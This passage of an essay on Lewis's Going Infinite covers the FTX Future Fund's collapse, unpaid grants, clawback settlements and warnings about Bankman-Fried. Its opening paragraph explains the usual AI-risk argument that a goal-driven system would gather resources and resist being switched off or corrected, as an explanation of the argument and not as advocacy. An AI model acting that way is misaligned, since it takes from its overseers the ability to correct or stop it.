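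The passage on longtermism also explains why someone might care about extinction, but not why they would expect AI to cause it. In the preface Lewis writes of an AI that "turned on mankind", which suggests a revolt, but the usual argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the AI turning hostile. It begins with a system that is very good at achieving goals and has been given one that only roughly matches what its makers want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and power, and a system can't pursue its goal after being switched off. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction, and the mismatch between its goal and its makers' wishes would do more damage as its power grew.

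Mowshowitz thinks Bankman-Fried's story in the book illustrates this argument. MacAskill had given a brilliant young man a number to maximise. The results were fine at Jane Street, where he was well supervised and honesty was rewarded. In crypto he no longer had that supervision, and he kept maximising in ways MacAskill had never intended. One man's story can't show how likely an AI system is to behave like this, and Bankman-Fried, unlike the system in the argument, lacked the power to avoid arrest.

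## The resignations of November 2022 and the money afterwards

Not long before the penthouse meeting, Nishad Singh told Lewis, "We're finally going to stop talking about doing good and start doing it." Within weeks, the Future Fund had no money or staff. The rest of *Going Infinite* follows the collapse of FTX and the search for its missing billions. The book came out too early to cover the larger settlements between FTX's estate and the charities FTX had funded.

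### From the run to the resignations

On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. If FTX got into trouble, FTT would lose its value just when Alameda needed to sell it. On 6 November, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy FTX that day but backed out the next.

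*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the team's resignation to Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023) dates the announcement to 11 November, but Reynolds's article was online by eight that morning.

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and Avital Balwit signed the letter. According to Lewis, Balwit had turned down a Rhodes Scholarship, first to run Flynn's campaign and then to help give away FTX's money. In the letter, they wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but didn't say it had happened, because they were still following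 the news online like everyone else. They also gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions in their personal capacities.

### Unpaid grants

The fund left about $90 million of the money it had promised unpaid, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. ChainCatcher reported that the fund had promised about $210 million in all. If that figure is right, grantees lost more than 40% of the money they had been promised.

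Payment by instalments made the losses harder to plan for, since a grantee could hire people with the first payment and never receive the next. The investigative news organisation ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried foundation. Fortune reported that the payments ProPublica expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would find other money to continue the work, which a researcher living on a single grant could hardly do.

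Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for FTX grantees to seek replacement funding. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause on most of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist funding, but it was still willing to consider FTX grantees in its focus areas. It then invited applications from grantees who had never received their FTX money, and from others who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. In the end it gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. Excluding its grants to organisations, that is less than 1% of the unpaid $90 million.

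### How a clawback works

Grantees who had already been paid now had to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. US law lets an estate reclaim gifts from the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat its creditors. The idea is that a company that can't pay its debts is giving away its creditors' money. The Future Fund made its first grants less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all its grants fell within the two years.

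A charity can lose such a case even if it did nothing wrong and has already spent the money on its work. A 1998 law protects some donations to charities, but only those from individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors.

1Day Sooner, a charity that works on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 from the fund in August 2022. It hadn't spent any of that money and told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to. But it had spent an earlier $25,000 grant from North Dimension, one of the companies in the FTX bankruptcy.

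The estate's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They concluded that the smallest weren't worth the legal costs. But many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters demanding the money back, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post Molly wrote for Open Philanthropy's legal team. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing.

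Most of the known settlements involved organisations close to effective altruism:

- Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paid $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, that equalled everything its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.
- BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also returned all its FTX money.
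- GiveWell, which recommends charities that work on global poverty and health, had received $1.5 million through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on to its top charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds, so that the estate wouldn't pursue the charities it had supported.

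In October 2023 the estate also asked a court to help it get information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had received, PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

### One grantee's bill

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. It received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the collapse. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says it offered the estate around $700,000, which was a large part of its remaining money and about 17.5 cents for each dollar of the grants.

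The estate rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and sued. It also claimed $1 million that FTX had put up as a deposit on a property purchase. The purchase closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, so by the time the deposit was due to be returned, Habryka's contacts at FTX had gone. He says the money was still with the title company and had never belonged to Lightcone.

Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its legal fees came to another 15% of the grants, or about $600,000. The total was roughly $2.3 million, more than half of the original $4 million, even though Lightcone had already done the work the grants funded.

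Jaan Tallinn, the early Alameda lender who also invested in Anthropic, provided the $1.7 million together with the organisation behind his grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In effect, they were paying for work that FTX had already funded with stolen money. They treated most of the $1.7 million as an advance. Whenever the programme recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half, until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million. Lightcone would therefore need $2.58 million in recommended grants to clear the debt.

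Habryka thinks the law treats charities badly and says that judges who had to rule against them have called for reform. A commenter replied that a charity at least got some work done with the money, whereas FTX's customers got nothing for it. The commenter added that a much shorter look-back period would encourage the owners of a failing company to give everything to charity before creditors could claim it.

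The commenter has the stronger argument about the rule, but customers gained little from it in this case. The $70 million was less than 1% of the $8.6 billion in missing deposits. By May 2024, the estate expected to pay most customers about 118% of their claims. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) describes investors who had bought customers' claims for a few cents on the dollar as the biggest winners. Some of what charities repaid in 2024 may therefore have gone to hedge funds. Nobody could have counted on such a recovery in November 2022, when a grantee with unspent money had good reason to think that customers would need it.

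The deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024. Molly's later post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, explains that most grantees the estate hadn't sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad may have to wait longer. One commenter in New Zealand expected to be completely sure only after six years. Another commenter, whose grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue, gave all of it to global poverty charities once the deadline had passed.

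### Who had heard what about Bankman-Fried

The signatories didn't say in their letter whether anyone had warned them about Bankman-Fried, and readers soon asked. The warnings went back to the walkout at Alameda. Lewis writes that on 9 April 2018 the entire management team and half the employees left, with between one and two million dollars in severance. They had wanted Bankman-Fried to leave instead, but he refused. Other effective altruists heard about the dispute, but there was "no smoking gun", only what Tara Mac Aulay called "one hundred small things". When Alameda and then FTX did well, some people began to wonder whether his critics had been wrong.

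More specific complaints appeared in the comments under the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that friends from early Alameda had told him Bankman-Fried took extreme risks and didn't separate investors' money from the firm's own. They also said he had registered the company in his name alone, despite an agreement to share ownership.

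Others who had left Alameda disagreed about this summary. One called it inaccurate, though largely right about the risk-taking, and wrote that "there's no elaborate conspiracy". Another thought Vaughan had overstated one point but got the substance right. A former employee with the username nbouscal recalled that Alameda had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from the gap between Japanese and foreign crypto prices, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before the walkout.

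It is much less clear who heard these complaints. At the time, nbouscal told at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but suspected that they took it as hyperbole. Nbouscal had also heard that colleagues spoke to leaders of the movement, but wasn't present for those conversations. Vaughan said he was confident that Beckstead and MacAskill knew about the broken ownership agreement and other problems. Another commenter doubted this, having asked around among the movement's leaders in 2021 and heard only that the split had been hard and that those who left felt cheated.

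Habryka had heard far more. Almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. They seemed afraid of retaliation and asked him to keep the details confidential. He had complained privately when effective altruists praised Bankman-Fried's Toyota Corolla and beanbag bed, because he was sure they knew that Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas. He still accepted FTX's money for Lightcone, reasoning that other funders would then have more to spend on better things.

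Nobody Habryka talked to had expected fraud on a large scale, and Vaughan said he wasn't accusing the fund's team of knowing about it. MacAskill wrote on Twitter on 11 November that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and hated himself for falling for the deception. He was denying that he knew about the fraud, but his statement doesn't show what he had heard about Alameda in 2018.

Effective Ventures commissioned an inquiry by the law firm Mintz, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of Effective Ventures had known of the crimes. MacAskill and Beckstead were both trustees when FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures acknowledged that there were concerns besides knowledge of the crimes, but it didn't publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

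A commenter who had known early on about Bankman-Fried's bad character asked what anyone should have done, since there was no evidence to take to the authorities and a public accusation could have been slander. The commenter had warned people privately that he couldn't be trusted and that FTX was risky. But private warnings reach only the people someone chooses to tell, and they get vaguer with each retelling because people fear retaliation. Another commenter suggested a prediction market on rumours about people in the movement, but Habryka pointed out that Bankman-Fried could probably have moved the odds with his own money.

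Ridge Barker, a lawyer, told Bloomberg News that charities couldn't be expected to discover what Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and a large Canadian pension fund had missed. This is a good defence of a small grantee. But in 2022 the research site Our World in Data refused $7.5 million from the fund after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE refused $485,000. Neither explained why, so they may not have suspected fraud.

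This defence is weaker for the people who ran the fund. They gave away Bankman-Fried's money full time and belonged to the same small movement as the people who had quit. The complaint about mixing investors' money with Alameda's own most resembled what later happened at FTX. If Beckstead or MacAskill heard it, they had a reason most investors lacked to ask where the money came from and who checked the accounts. Even if they had asked, Bankman-Fried probably would not have told them the truth, since he was lying to his customers and investors.

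### The signatories since 2022

All five signatories went on to work on AI or write about it. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has written about who should pay for large-scale damage caused by AI. Beckstead helped found the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for laws on the safety of advanced AI, and MacAskill co-wrote a 2025 paper on preparing for AI to speed up technological change. Balwit joined Anthropic as chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

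Aschenbrenner joined a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published a long essay arguing that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, much sooner than the Future Fund had thought likely. He then started an investment fund based on that view.
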